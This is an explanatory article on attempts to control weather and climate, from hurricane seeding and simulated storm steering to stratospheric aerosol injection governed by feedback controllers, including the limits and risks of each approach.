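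A system that large would take far too long to come close to a target by itself. Suppose a system takes 100 steps to come close enough when one number has to match. If ten independent numbers have to match at once, it will take about 100¹⁰ steps, or a hundred billion billion. Miyoshi and Sun's method avoids the wait by starting from the system's current state, but it still needs at least one forecast with a good outcome to aim for. With three variables and two wings, three forecasts were usually enough to find one. But a weather ensemble of a practical size might contain no forecast in which a particular storm misses a particular city.

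The three equations also lack the strong butterfly effect. The formula for repeated correction uses a single growth rate, but in the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, so the formula would underestimate how quickly a controller loses track of small features. The forecasts in the 2022 experiment used the same equations as the system being controlled. A weather controller would have to use an imperfect model, so it could push in the wrong direction.

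Keeping the system on one wing is also much simpler than anything people would want from the weather. Miyoshi and Sun warn that even the chosen wing may not be desirable in every respect, and that anyone attempting real control would have to assess every possible side effect.

Finally, a push in a simulation is just a number added to another number. It requires no effort, takes effect immediately and can point in any direction. Nobody has built a device that can do the same to the atmosphere. In Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*, the meteorologist Eugenia Kalnay suggested briefly changing the drag of wind turbines to reduce rain during a flood or increase it during a drought, but stressed that the example was hypothetical.

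## Storms: attempts and plans to weaken or divert them

Researchers can alter a simulated storm by changing a few numbers, but they need aircraft, ships or chemicals to alter a real one. The United States government tried for about twenty years to weaken hurricanes from the air and could not show that it had weakened any. Later researchers have mostly used computers to look for smaller interventions in better-chosen places.

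### Seeding hurricanes

A hurricane gets its energy from warm sea water. The water evaporates, rises in a ring of thunderstorms around the calm eye, and condenses. Condensation releases heat, which keeps the air rising. This ring, the *eyewall*, has the strongest winds. In many clouds, some water stays liquid well below its freezing point, and crystals of silver iodide can make this *supercooled* water freeze. Adding such particles to a cloud is called *cloud seeding*.

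On 16 September 1961, an aircraft took eight canisters of silver iodide into the eyewall of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft measured a drop in the energy of the winds nearby (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, 2025). The following July, the US Navy and the Department of Commerce set up Project Stormfury to test the method. It ran until the early 1980s.

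NOAA, the US agency responsible for weather research, describes the theory behind it, which had four steps.

1. Silver iodide freezes supercooled water in the clouds just outside the eyewall, which releases heat.
2. The heat makes those clouds grow and compete with the eyewall.
3. A new eyewall forms further from the centre.
4. Air spiralling inwards now stops further out, so it spins more slowly, like a skater with her arms stretched out.

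If the air kept all its spin, its speed multiplied by its distance from the centre would stay the same, and an eyewall 10% wider would have winds about 9% slower. Friction removes some of the spin, so the reduction would be smaller. But a hurricane's destructive power rises steeply with its wind speed, and NOAA considers that even a 10% reduction would have been worthwhile.

The most impressive test was in August 1969, on Hurricane Debbie, which was more than 1,000 km from the project's base in Puerto Rico. According to U.S. Naval Weather Service Command and NOAA's *Project Stormfury* (1970), the report on that season, five Navy jets reached the storm about two hours apart. Each dropped 208 canisters along a line leading outwards from the strongest winds. Debbie's maximum wind fell by 31% that day, and by 15% when the crews seeded it again two days later. The report called the experiments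 "very impressive" but said seeding was not proven to be the cause, because hurricanes sometimes change that much by themselves. In 1969 Lorenz was also on the project's five-member advisory panel and published his argument for a finite limit on weather forecasts.

### Telling an effect from a natural change

Stormfury seeded only four hurricanes, on a total of eight days. Winds fell by 10 to 30% on four of those days, and the project's scientists blamed the other four on badly placed seeding or unsuitable storms. Almost any treatment looks effective if researchers explain away its failures. If winds in unseeded hurricanes fell that much on half of all days, chance alone would produce about four such drops in eight days.

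More seeding would have helped, but few storms qualified. The 1969 rules allowed seeding only if the hurricane's centre had at most a 10% chance of coming within 50 miles of a populated area in the next 24 hours. Two storms met the rules that year, and one of them was too weak and poorly formed to be worth seeding.

A rough calculation shows that the project was far from having enough data to tell whether seeding worked. If the natural change in a hurricane's maximum wind over a day has a standard deviation of 15%, researchers would need about 35 seeded days and 35 unseeded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a real reduction of 10%. At Stormfury's rate, the seeding alone would have taken nearly ninety years.

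In the late 1970s the researchers began studying unseeded hurricanes. They found that strong hurricanes often grow a new outer eyewall and weaken without any help. Seeding was supposed to cause the same changes, so nobody can tell whether it weakened Debbie. They also found that hurricane clouds contain plenty of natural ice and very little supercooled water. Silver iodide therefore had almost nothing to freeze, which makes it unlikely that seeding weakened the storm. NOAA's *30th Anniversary of Project STORMFURY evaluation article* credits four NOAA scientists with bringing these findings together in 1985.

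According to the 1985 evaluation, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *The rise and fall of Project Stormfury*, controlling hurricanes had been a "captivating" goal that seemed physically attainable at first. A separate project in Florida had also failed to show that seeding was useful, and US government money for weather modification dried up.

A forecast of Debbie's winds without seeding, accurate to within a few per cent, would have given researchers something to compare the seeded storm with. But the clouds would still have held too little supercooled water for seeding to work.

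### Calculating the smallest push

Stormfury's planners used a theory of how hurricanes work to decide where to seed. In 2002 the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed instead using a computer to calculate a series of small, precise changes that would control the world's weather. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner tried a small part of this on a simulated hurricane, in a way they admitted was crude.

They used *4D-Var*, a data assimilation method that weather services already relied on. It normally looks for a starting state that stays close to the previous forecast and also leads to the weather that instruments then observe. Hoffman's group replaced the observations with a goal. In outline, the computer minimises

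cost = (size of the change now)² + (distance from the goal later)²

In *Using 4d-VAR to move a simulated hurricane in a mesoscale model* (2002), the goal was a state of the model six hours ahead with the hurricane in a different place. The computer works backwards through the model, much as Vonich and Hakim later did with GraphCast, to find the best compromise between two terms. The first keeps the change to the model's starting conditions small, and the second makes it large enough to move the hurricane.

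Discover's *Harnessing the Weather* reports that, in these simulations, changes to wind and temperature of "no more than 3 to 5 degrees" would have turned Hurricane Iniki away from land in 1992 and weakened Hurricane Andrew the same year. But Sawada and colleagues list the fullest account of the method, Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues' *A 4D‐Var study on the potential of weather control* (2005), among the studies that changed conditions across an entire storm. Warming a disc of air 500 km across and 1 km deep by one degree takes about 66 terawatt-hours, roughly three-quarters of the electricity the world generates in a day.

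Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues (2005), in *Controlling the evolution of a simulated hurricane through optimal perturbations*, said that small changes might control the atmosphere if people could observe and model it well enough. But their experiments did not test how good the observations and models would have to be. Sawada and colleagues point out that earlier studies treated one simulation as the truth and compared it with a second simulation that included the change. The controller in such a study knows exactly what the storm would do without the change, which no real controller would know.

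The same calculation can also be used now for warnings, which Henderson and colleagues called *exigent forecasting*. A forecaster works out what change would put a city in danger, rather than what change would save it. If that change is smaller than the uncertainty in today's measurements, the danger is real even though the main forecast shows the storm missing. This sensitivity is discouraging for control, because if a tiny push could divert a storm, nobody knows the storm's path, and the push might send it towards the city it was going to miss.

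### A cyclone corrected every hour

Sawada and colleagues did not assume perfect foresight. They used the design of Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, in which the controller receives only noisy observations of a simulated "nature", and applied it to a detailed model of the atmosphere. As far as they knew, nobody had published such a test before.

Sawada and colleagues simulated an idealised cyclone over a 2,000 km square of ocean at 27 °C, with uniform surroundings and a grid of 5 km squares. They created 101 versions that differed slightly in initial humidity, picked one at random to represent the real storm, and gave the controller the other 100 as its ensemble. The storm developed for three days, and then the controller assimilated observations for four. For the next 72 hours it repeated this cycle every hour.

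1. Use new observations to update the estimate of the storm's state.
2. Run 100 forecasts, each one hour long.
3. Treat the goal as if it were an observation from an hour in the future, and calculate which change to the present state would fit it. The goal was a central pressure of 960 hectopascals. The storm's pressure was about 955 at the start, and a higher pressure means a weaker storm.
4. Throw away everything except reductions in water vapour, in the lowest layer of air, within 500 km of the eye. Adding vapour, or removing it at high altitude, seemed technically unrealistic.
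5. Keep the change only in grid squares where it is large compared with the uncertainty, and apply it to nature.

For the last step, Sawada and colleagues tried six thresholds. With a threshold of 0, the controller could dry almost all the surrounding air near the surface. With a threshold of 0.95, it could dry only the squares where the ratio of change to uncertainty was at least 95% of the highest ratio.

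The cyclone weakened by a similar amount at every threshold from 0 to 0.925, though at the higher ones the effect took more than a day to appear. At 0.95 the storm did not weaken. These results slightly overstate how well the sparse settings performed relative to the lower thresholds, because the controller acted less strongly as the pressure approached the goal. With the lower thresholds, it could have weakened the storm further.

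With the sparser settings, most of the drying took place about 250 km from the centre. This seems to have dried air flowing towards the most active thunderstorms, which then released less heat in the eyewall, and the winds dropped. Nobody had programmed this mechanism into the controller. The method is attractive mainly because a user can state a goal and use the calculation to search for where and when to act.

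The area treated in any one hour could be under 1,000 km², or 40 grid squares. An earlier study of cooling the sea surface found that about 100,000 km² would have to be treated and concluded that the plan was futile. But within the smaller area, the controller removed about half a gram of vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, equivalent to 25 to 50% of the evaporation from the sea. Over 1,000 km², that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water in an hour.

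Sawada and colleagues suggest that *surfactants* might do this, because these chemicals spread over water in a thin film and have cut evaporation by up to 50% in ideal conditions. Nobody knows whether such a film would survive under a cyclone or what it would do to marine life. The area to be treated also moved around the storm, so ships would have to keep changing position in dangerous seas.

The controller also had almost perfect information. Every hour it received the wind to within 0.1 metres per second and the temperature to within 0.1 °C at about a million points, covering every second grid point in each direction. Aircraft sample a real hurricane along only a few lines. The same model produced both the simulated weather and the forecasts, and Sawada and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on enough storms to estimate how often it would succeed. They say they were not trying to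 prove that cyclones are controllable. Their result makes hourly control look plausible if measurements are nearly free of error, but the actuator remains an obvious difficulty.

### Errors from outside

The simulated cyclone had nothing around it to interfere, whereas a real one is part of an atmosphere that nobody controls. In the August 2026 paper on regional control, Sawada worked out how long a controller could manage one region while leaving everything else alone. Let the "gap" be the difference between the actual weather and the weather that the controller wants. The *control window*, T, is the time until the gap inside the region becomes larger than it was at the start:

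T ≈ (1/λ) × ln[ (γ + λ) × G_in / (b × G_out) ]

Here

- λ is the rate at which the gap grows outside the region;
- γ is the rate at which the controller shrinks the gap inside it;
- b is how strongly the weather outside affects the weather inside; and
- G_in and G_out are the gaps inside and outside at the start.

The formula assumes that the controller is strong enough to remove the original gap quickly. Control eventually fails because the gap outside keeps growing and flows in.

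Stronger actuators help about as little as better thermometers help a forecaster, because the window grows only logarithmically with γ. If γ is already much larger than λ, doubling it adds one doubling time to the window. When gaps outside double every day and a half, a fleet twice as powerful would keep control for only a day and a half longer.

Choosing a different target can help more. Sawada recommends one that differs from the natural weather only inside the region, which makes G_out small. The formula also gives a longer window when G_in is large, but this is partly because of how it defines success. A larger initial gap takes longer to exceed, so a long window doesn't necessarily mean the weather ends up close to what people wanted.

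Sawada tested this with an equation that produces chaotic, changing patterns on a flat surface. The controlled patch covered about 0.4% of the area. Each of 100 trials paired a "natural" pattern with a slightly different target. When enough strong actuators covered the whole surface, the two patterns came together and stayed together. When the same actuators covered only the patch, the gap between the patterns there shrank briefly and then grew. This window was much longer in some trials than in others, even with identical actuators. Comparing the gaps inside and outside the patch explained part of the difference. The formula could not predict each window exactly because it leaves out how the flow carries errors from place to place.

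Sawada's example of a promising target is an isolated storm cloud that the surrounding winds hardly affect. A hurricane's path looks much less promising, because the surrounding winds determine it.

### Weather jiu-jitsu

Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), of Arizona State University, want to push those surrounding winds. Their essay *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, in the journal *PLOS Water*, argues that Stormfury tried to change the wrong thing. Instead of weakening a hurricane, they would disturb the jet stream, the band of fast high-altitude wind that helps to steer it, and let the atmosphere's instability amplify the disturbance.

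They tested the idea in Aurora, a learned weather model. To choose where to intervene, they calculated *finite-time Lyapunov exponents*, which measure how fast neighbouring parts of the flow separate over a few days, and looked for the highest values upstream of the event. They then changed the model's temperature and humidity once, at two or three places, and continued the forecast. They report three results.

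| Event | Change in the Aurora simulation |
|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Track moved by about 322 km, after a push seven days before landfall |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | Lowest temperatures about 10 °C less extreme |
| Atmospheric river, 2022 (a long band of very moist air) | About 5% less moisture transported |

ASU News' *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (2026) gives the Texas figure as 50 degrees Fahrenheit. A difference of 10 °C is 18 °F, so the 50 probably comes from mistakenly converting 10 °C as a thermometer reading.

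According to the essay's summary, control needs less than 2% of the system's energy, but that figure comes from toy models, including Lorenz's three equations. The changes made in Aurora were large. They altered the air temperature at the chosen places by 6.7 to 10.4 °C, which Huang and colleagues describe as a simulation of cloud seeding. Freezing one gram of supercooled water in each kilogram of air warms the air by only about a third of a degree, so warming it by 6.7 °C would take 20 grams. Even dense storm clouds usually hold only a few grams per kilogram. Condensing vapour releases over seven times as much heat per gram as freezing water, so seeding might produce that much warming by setting off a strong new updraught, but Huang and colleagues have not shown that it would.

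Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, told Gizmodo (*Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*) that the plan involves a trade-off between energy and predictability. A smaller push needs more time to grow, so people must act earlier, when they know less about what the storm will do. If the effect of a push doubles every day and a half, a push made seven days ahead grows about 25-fold and one made three and a half days ahead grows about fivefold, so the later push would have to be about five times as large.

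Huang told ASU News that Aurora correctly predicted five days before landfall that Sandy would strike New York and New Jersey, which gave the group confidence in the model. But the push came two days before that, when the storm was only just forming in the Caribbean. Huang and colleagues already knew that Sandy would become a disaster and where it would strike. Without that knowledge, a real controller would have to act on many storms that were going to miss, and could send one of those into a city.

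Emanuel also noticed that the diverted Sandy still passed dangerously close to Cape Cod and Nantucket, and warned that anyone who protected New Jersey but harmed Nantucket could expect to be sued. Huang replied that the aim had been to show a measurable shift, and that a working system would keep correcting the storm's course towards the open ocean.

### Can Aurora test the idea?

A learned model is useful for a first search because it can try thousands of pushes with little computation, and Aurora forecasts real storms well. The Center for Hydrologic Innovations' *Atmosphere Publication* (2026) reports that Aurora gave reliable guidance up to seven days ahead across a range of extreme events. However, those forecasts were of undisturbed weather. Past weather contains few, if any, patches of air that suddenly warm by 10 °C for no physical reason, so good forecasts are weak evidence that Aurora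 would respond to one as real air does.

Selz and Craig's 2026 comparison of six learned models raises another doubt about the Sandy result, because one of the six, Aurora, showed no sign of the strong butterfly effect. In the physics-based model they used for comparison, tiny differences grew fastest where it was raining, and cloud seeding is meant to make rain or snow. In the real atmosphere, the push would therefore set off rapidly growing disturbances that Aurora leaves out, making the storm's final position less certain than the simulation suggests. The comparison doesn't directly refute the Sandy result, since a push of several degrees is much larger than the differences they studied, and Aurora may simulate quite realistically how a large disturbance travels downstream.

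Slow error growth could also lead Aurora to underestimate how far a small push would move a storm. The extra movement wouldn't help much in steering the storm, because it could be in any direction. The 322 km shift is about as large as the typical error in a hurricane forecast made several days ahead, so a single pair of simulations can't show that the storm would have gone out to sea.

The Aurora experiments justify a harder test, but they don't show that anyone could have saved New York from Sandy. Researchers could repeat the pushes in an ensemble from a physics-based model that simulates thunderstorms, and compare them with equally strong pushes in randomly chosen places. If the random pushes moved Sandy just as far, careful targeting would have no benefit. If Sandy went out to sea in nearly all the targeted runs but its path varied widely in the others, the idea would deserve much more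 attention. Huang and colleagues say they need large sets of simulations with and without pushes.

### What could deliver the push

Cloud seeding works in some conditions. In 2017 the SNOWIE experiment seeded winter clouds over the mountains of Idaho, and CU Boulder's *Can Cloud Seeding Stem the Water Crisis?* (2024) describes it as the first to measure accurately how much snow seeding had produced. Its evidence was also more direct than any Stormfury had. Huang and colleagues report that radar, aircraft instruments and chemical tracers let the researchers follow the whole process, from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground.

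But SNOWIE's success does not easily carry over to steering storms. Seeding draws precipitation out of existing clouds, and silver iodide works only if they contain supercooled water. The most sensitive place in the jet stream may have no such cloud on the day someone needs to push there. For this reason, Emanuel doubts that seeding is the best tool. Science Feedback says that scientists still disagree about how effective seeding is in general, and that one hurricane can release more power than all the world's electrical grids combined. Overpowering a hurricane is therefore not feasible, but a well-placed push would not need to match the storm's power.

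Upmanu Lall, who co-wrote the essay, has suggested using lasers to draw lightning to a single point in a cloud, and told ASU News that this might release up to a terawatt-hour of energy. A typical flash carries roughly a billion joules, so a terawatt-hour would take more than three million flashes, nearly as many as occur worldwide in a day. Other researchers have proposed offshore wind turbines, fleets of power-generating sailing ships, and particles sprayed into the clouds. Sawada and colleagues list these as ideas that have been simulated, not as working methods.

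Several governments nevertheless pay for weather modification. China runs the largest programme, mostly to increase rain and suppress hail, and the United Arab Emirates seeds clouds for rain. Japan aims, more ambitiously, to control extreme weather. Its Moonshot Goal 8, a state research programme, is meant to demonstrate by 2050 that modifying the weather is feasible, and it funded Sawada and colleagues' cyclone simulation.

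Lall's group first wants to show in simulations that it can observe a storm after each push and adjust the next push accordingly. It would then fly an aircraft to a storm in the southern hemisphere that was expected to stay over the ocean, and try to change its course. Stormfury, which followed a similar safety rule, didn't settle whether seeding worked. If the storm changed course, it would still be unclear whether the pushes were responsible, because storms often depart from their forecasts without intervention.

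A trial over many storms could remove that doubt if the researchers tossed a coin before each one to decide whether to push it left or right of its forecast path. If the pushes had no effect, each storm would have an even chance of ending up on the chosen side, and nine or more storms out of ten would do so in only about one trial in a hundred.

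## The climate: holding global temperature with reflective particles

Unlike the path of a hurricane, global temperature is an average over the whole planet and a year of weather, so someone might control it without knowing where any storm will go. The best-studied plan is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft release a gas high in the atmosphere, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. In climate models, a rule that adjusts the amount of gas once a year can hold the average temperature steady for decades, but rainfall still changes. Nobody has tried this on the real planet.

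### Why climate projections outlast weather forecasts

A forecast for a particular day is useless after two weeks or so, yet climate scientists publish projections for 2070. They can do this because the planet's average temperature depends mainly on how much heat it absorbs from the Sun and how much escapes to space. The simplest model of this balance is

C × dT/dt = F − kT

Here

- T is the warming since pre-industrial times, in °C;
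- F is the extra heating from greenhouse gases, in watts per square metre;
- k is the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming, about 1.3 watts per square metre; and
- C is the heat needed to warm the surface by one degree, most of which goes into the upper ocean.

Warming stops when F = kT, so the planet warms by F/k in total. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about 3 °C. The planet absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so reflecting 1% of that would remove 2.4 watts and cool the planet by about 1.8 °C.

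Errors in the starting temperature shrink over time in this equation. If the heat goes into the top 70 metres of the ocean, C/k is about five years, and two planets that start a tenth of a degree apart are about a hundredth of a degree apart ten years later. Detailed climate models include chaotic weather, but it mostly adds small fluctuations to the average temperature. Richter, Visioni and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system*, made extra runs of one such model by changing the temperature at the first step by no more than a ten-trillionth of a degree. Chaos soon gives such runs completely different weather, but their global temperatures rose at nearly the same pace until 2069.

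Projections are uncertain mainly because nobody knows future emissions, which determine F, or exactly how clouds will respond to warming, which affects k. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers warming of 2.5 to 4 °C likely if carbon dioxide doubles, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6 to 1.0. Better measurements of today's weather would not narrow that range.

### How the particles cool the planet

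Sulphur dioxide released in the stratosphere turns into sulphuric acid, which condenses into droplets. High-altitude winds spread the droplets around the globe and towards the poles, and the droplets gradually sink out of the stratosphere. They last 12 to 18 months there, according to Roberts (2026) in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*. Similar particles from burning fossil fuels last only days or weeks in the lower atmosphere because they fall as acid rain, so a given amount of sulphur reflects far more sunlight in the stratosphere.

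Volcanoes have shown that reflective particles can cool the planet. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Von Neumann based his estimate for Krakatoa on the same effect. The droplets' short life makes the temperature easier to control, because an excessive dose wears off by itself, but it also means that the flights can't stop for long.

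### A thermostat with a yearly setting

*On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering* (2017) used a one-temperature model like the equation above to calculate the best way to vary the reflectivity of an artificial particle layer over time. A plan calculated in advance depends on accurate estimates of k and of how much the particles reflect. Douglas MacMartin, Ben Kravitz and others instead developed a feedback controller, which corrects the dose as results come in.

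Early simulations released the particles near the equator. They cooled the tropics too much and the poles too little, and they could shift the tropical rain belt by cooling one hemisphere more than the other. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, therefore gave their controller three targets:

- T0, the global average temperature;
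- T1, the average of temperature × sin(latitude), which rises when the north warms more than the south; and
- T2, the average of temperature × (3 sin²(latitude) − 1)/2, which rises when the poles warm more than the tropics.

After each simulated year, the controller follows three steps.

1. Calculate T0, T1 and T2 for that year and compare them with their targets.
2. Change the total quantity of particles to correct T0, then their balance between north and south to correct T1, then their balance between the equator and the poles to correct T2.
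3. Work out how much sulphur dioxide this requires at 30° S, 15° S, 15° N and 30° N, and inject it at those rates for the next year.

A stripped-down rule for T0 alone shows why such a controller can tolerate bad estimates:

next year's injection = this year's injection + g × (temperature − target)

Suppose its designers believe that a million tonnes a year cools the planet by 0.1 °C, and they set g at 5 million tonnes per degree to remove half of any gap each year. If the particles are half as effective as believed, the rule removes a quarter of the gap each year and still reaches the target. But if they are more than four times as effective, each correction overshoots the target by more than the gap it was meant to close, and the temperature swings more widely each year. Because the ocean responds slowly, the actual limit is lower than four times, so a real controller would have to make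 smaller corrections.

### What happened in the simulations

Researchers have used this controller in two large sets of simulations, GLENS and ARISE. *CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project* describes GLENS, which used a scenario with very high emissions. Richter and colleagues designed ARISE to be more realistic, with moderate emissions, a later start and injection at about 21.5 km, which adapted existing aircraft could probably reach.

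| | GLENS | ARISE, first set |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 10 |
| Years of injection | 2020 to the end of the century | 2035 to 2069 |
| Target | Temperatures of about 2020 | 1.5 °C above pre-industrial |
| Sulphur dioxide in the final year | 51 million tonnes (in Kravitz and colleagues' original run) | About 10 million tonnes |
| Main injection latitudes | 30° N and 30° S | 15° S |

The GLENS dose equals more than two Pinatubo eruptions every year. Kravitz and colleagues reported that their original run met all three targets, but Lee, MacMartin and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives*, found that the GLENS runs met the targets for T0 and T1 but did not fully return the temperature difference between the equator and the poles to its target. Because the targets were yearly averages, summers in the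 original run were also too cool and winters too warm.

In ARISE, the average of the ten runs stayed very close to all three targets, although individual runs varied. Over most of the globe, the yearly temperature was within half a degree of its level in the reference period. The main exception was the northern North Atlantic, which stayed too cold.

With injection, global rainfall fell below the reference level, whereas it rose without injection. Sunlight at the surface drives evaporation, while carbon dioxide warms partly by trapping heat in the air. Blocking enough sunlight to cancel the warming therefore reduces evaporation by more than the warming had increased it. Richter and colleagues found drier conditions over northern South America, South Africa and northernmost Australia, and wetter ones over India.

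The controller had the same kinds of target in both projects, but it injected more particles in the north in GLENS and more in the south in ARISE. Richter and colleagues attribute this to the projects' different emissions and to changes between versions of the climate model in how clouds, rain and Atlantic currents respond. A fixed schedule based on the older model would have put the particles in the wrong places according to the newer one. The yearly corrections avoided this problem, but they could not show which version is closer to the real climate.

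### Three controls for a whole planet

The controller has only three quantities to adjust, even with four injection sites. They describe the layer's *optical depth*, a measure of how much sunlight it blocks. Lee and colleagues write them as ℓ0 for the global average, ℓ1 for the imbalance between north and south, and ℓ2 for the extra amount towards the poles. If the climate responds roughly in proportion to the particles, any goal, such as restoring Arctic sea ice, becomes an equation of the form

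aℓ0 + bℓ1 + cℓ2 = d

where d is the change wanted and a, b and c are the effects of each adjustment. Three suitable equations fix all three quantities. A fourth goal, such as normal rainfall in the Amazon, will then be met only by luck.

Even three goals may be impossible to meet, because aircraft can add particles but can't remove them. When north and south need equal treatment, Lee and colleagues' approximate formula for their model gives 30 × (ℓ0 − ℓ2) million tonnes a year at each of the 15° sites and 40 × ℓ2 million at each of the 30° sites. If ℓ0 is 0.10 and ℓ2 is 0.05, each 15° site gets 1.5 million tonnes and each 30° site gets 2 million. If the poles need more cooling and ℓ2 has to rise to 0.15, the formula gives minus 1.5 million tonnes at each 15° site. GLENS failed to restore T2 because injections can't be negative.

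The controller can manage rainfall if its operators give up other targets. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues used the three quantities to control average global rainfall, the position of the tropical rain belt and the extent of Arctic sea ice. Rainfall stayed within 1% of its goal and the rain belt within 5%, but too little sea ice returned. When they targeted global temperature instead of global rainfall, too much sea ice returned.

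More injection sites would add some control, but winds spread the particles around each circle of latitude, so no choice of sites could shade Spain without shading Turkey. Local extremes also change with the averages, often for the better. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* describes an analysis by Lala Kounta and colleagues of marine heatwaves in the ARISE simulations. Limiting warming to about 1.4 °C made the heatwaves 25% less intense. Limiting it to about 1.1 °C made them 75% less intense but required up to twice as much sulphur dioxide. Even so, nobody could use the particles to prevent a heatwave on a particular reef in a particular summer.

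### A computer that designs the cooling

In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (September 2026), Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay used a method related to Vonich and Hakim's search for better starting states. They warmed the sea surface by 4 °C everywhere in a physics-based model of the atmosphere, then used a computer to calculate how much to cool five bands of ocean. Every eight simulated days, it worked backwards through the model to find the cooling that would bring land temperatures closest to their original values.

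Land temperatures returned to normal in about ten weeks, and over the final year the method removed 92% of the warming on land. When the goal was only the average land temperature, the computer concentrated the cooling near the equator and dried out the tropical rain belt. Rainfall and evaporation also came close to their original values when the goal included the geographic pattern of land temperatures, although neither was part of the goal.

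The result also shows why chaos matters less here than for storms. The calculated effect of a change in cooling was accurate for periods of up to 14 days but unreliable by 28, because the calculation followed a single chaotic trajectory. The true effect on a long average remains modest over any period. Holding each band's cooling constant at its average worked about as well as changing it every eight days, so the controller gained almost nothing by adjusting to the weather.

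The cooling pattern also worked in two models with learned components, where it restored temperature and rainfall better than cooling every band by 4 °C. But Dubey and colleagues changed the sea temperature directly, leaving out the particles and the ocean's own response, which make real injection hard to aim. Their experiment is good evidence about how to choose a goal, but much weaker evidence that aircraft could achieve it.

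Researchers are also training *emulators*, neural networks that imitate full climate models but run faster, so they could test far more injection plans. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced a training set with 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first such dataset to include aerosol injection. An emulator trained on these simulations will also reproduce the climate models' mistakes, so it can speed up the search for a plan but can't show that the plan would work in the real atmosphere.

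### How long before anyone could tell

A controller that acts on yearly temperatures will sometimes respond to chance variation. An El Niño year is warm for natural reasons, but the controller still responds as if the particles had cooled too little. *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control* examines how such natural swings change the amount that the ARISE controller injects. The amount of sulphate in the air differed by up to 15% between ARISE runs, partly because the controller responded to these swings. The particles' effect on global temperature is still large enough to stand out from them within a few years.

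Local rainfall is much noisier. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall typically varies by 15% and injection reduces it by 5%. Averaging over N years cuts the random variation to 15%/√N, so it takes 36 years for the reduction to be twice as large as the remaining variation, even if the earlier average is known exactly. *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering* (MacMartin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared a world held at 1.5 °C by injection with one held there by lower greenhouse gas levels. The difference in global rainfall exceeded natural variability after 11 years, but in many regions the differences in temperature and rainfall were still within natural variability in 2100.

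It may also take years to work out which injection strategy somebody is using. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) simulated five strategies that released particles at different latitudes to hold the same global temperature. They trained a statistical classifier on two runs of each strategy and tested it on a third. The classifier could not reliably tell the strategies apart until 8 to 14 years after injection began. Its best accuracy in any year was 87%, compared with 20% for guessing. Global temperature was almost useless for telling the strategies apart because they were all designed to produce the same one.

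Other signals appear sooner. Petchetti and Visioni cite an earlier classifier that could detect injection after about five years, and another that could identify uncoordinated injection at a single latitude within two. These tests used only the surface climate, and satellites that measure the particles directly should detect injection faster. But satellite measurements can't show whether the particles caused a particular drought, which a government demanding compensation would need to know.

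### What feedback cannot repair

Yearly corrections can compensate for some ignorance of the physics. In the interview with Roberts, Gruener, who runs the research organisation Reflective, discusses a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. A larger dose makes the droplets grow, and bigger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner, so each extra tonne of sulphur cools less than the last. The controller can respond by increasing the dose, but that also increases side effects it doesn't measure, such as heating of the stratosphere and damage to the ozone layer.

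A more serious problem is a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which part of the climate keeps changing even if the original cause goes away. The energy-balance equation has no such threshold, so in that equation removing the extra heating always brings the temperature back. An ice sheet that has begun to collapse might not recover when the heating is removed. In ARISE, the Atlantic current that carries warm water north regained only part of its lost strength, although global temperature was on target. A controller aimed at average temperature could therefore meet its target while this current or an ice sheet was failing. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* lists the current's tipping behaviour and the response of ice sheets as research projects that would each take three to five years.

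Stopping the injections would expose whatever warming they had been hiding. Suppose that is 1 °C. Once the particles have gone, the energy-balance equation gives

warming regained after t years = 1 °C × (1 − exp(−t/5))

That is 0.63 °C after five years and 0.86 °C after ten, or about three times the current rate of warming. Heat flowing into the deep ocean would slow this somewhat. In GLENS, where the droplets offset several degrees of warming by the end of the century, the rebound would be much larger. Because the droplets last for a year or more, a few weeks without flights would do little harm, and another country might have time to take over. A war or economic collapse that grounded every fleet would be far more dangerous. So would a deliberate decision to stop, unless governments reduced the dose gradually over decades.

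### From simulations to the sky

Almost all the evidence on reflective particles comes from computer simulations, laboratory experiments and volcanic eruptions. The Bulgarian news article *Блокиране на слънцето* (bglobal.bg) reports that researchers have released small amounts of aerosol outdoors in two experiments since 2008, in Russia and the United Kingdom. Universities cancelled other planned experiments in the UK and Sweden after public opposition.

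According to the same article, Stardust Solutions, a private company, raised $60 million to develop a reflective particle that it says will not be a sulphate. The company had not disclosed what the particle was, but it hoped to move from indoor to outdoor tests. A new material might avoid sulphate's damage to the ozone layer, but researchers could not check its effects against those of a volcanic eruption, as they can with sulphate.

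Reflective proposes a series of experiments, each of which would have to succeed before the next began. Small outdoor releases of particles would take 4 to 8 years, cost $70 million to $150 million and reduce the uncertainty about cooling by roughly a quarter. Tests of how particles spread around the globe could cost over a billion dollars and reduce that uncertainty by about two-thirds. Even then, cooling the planet and observing the results might be the only way to answer the remaining questions about rainfall and tipping points.

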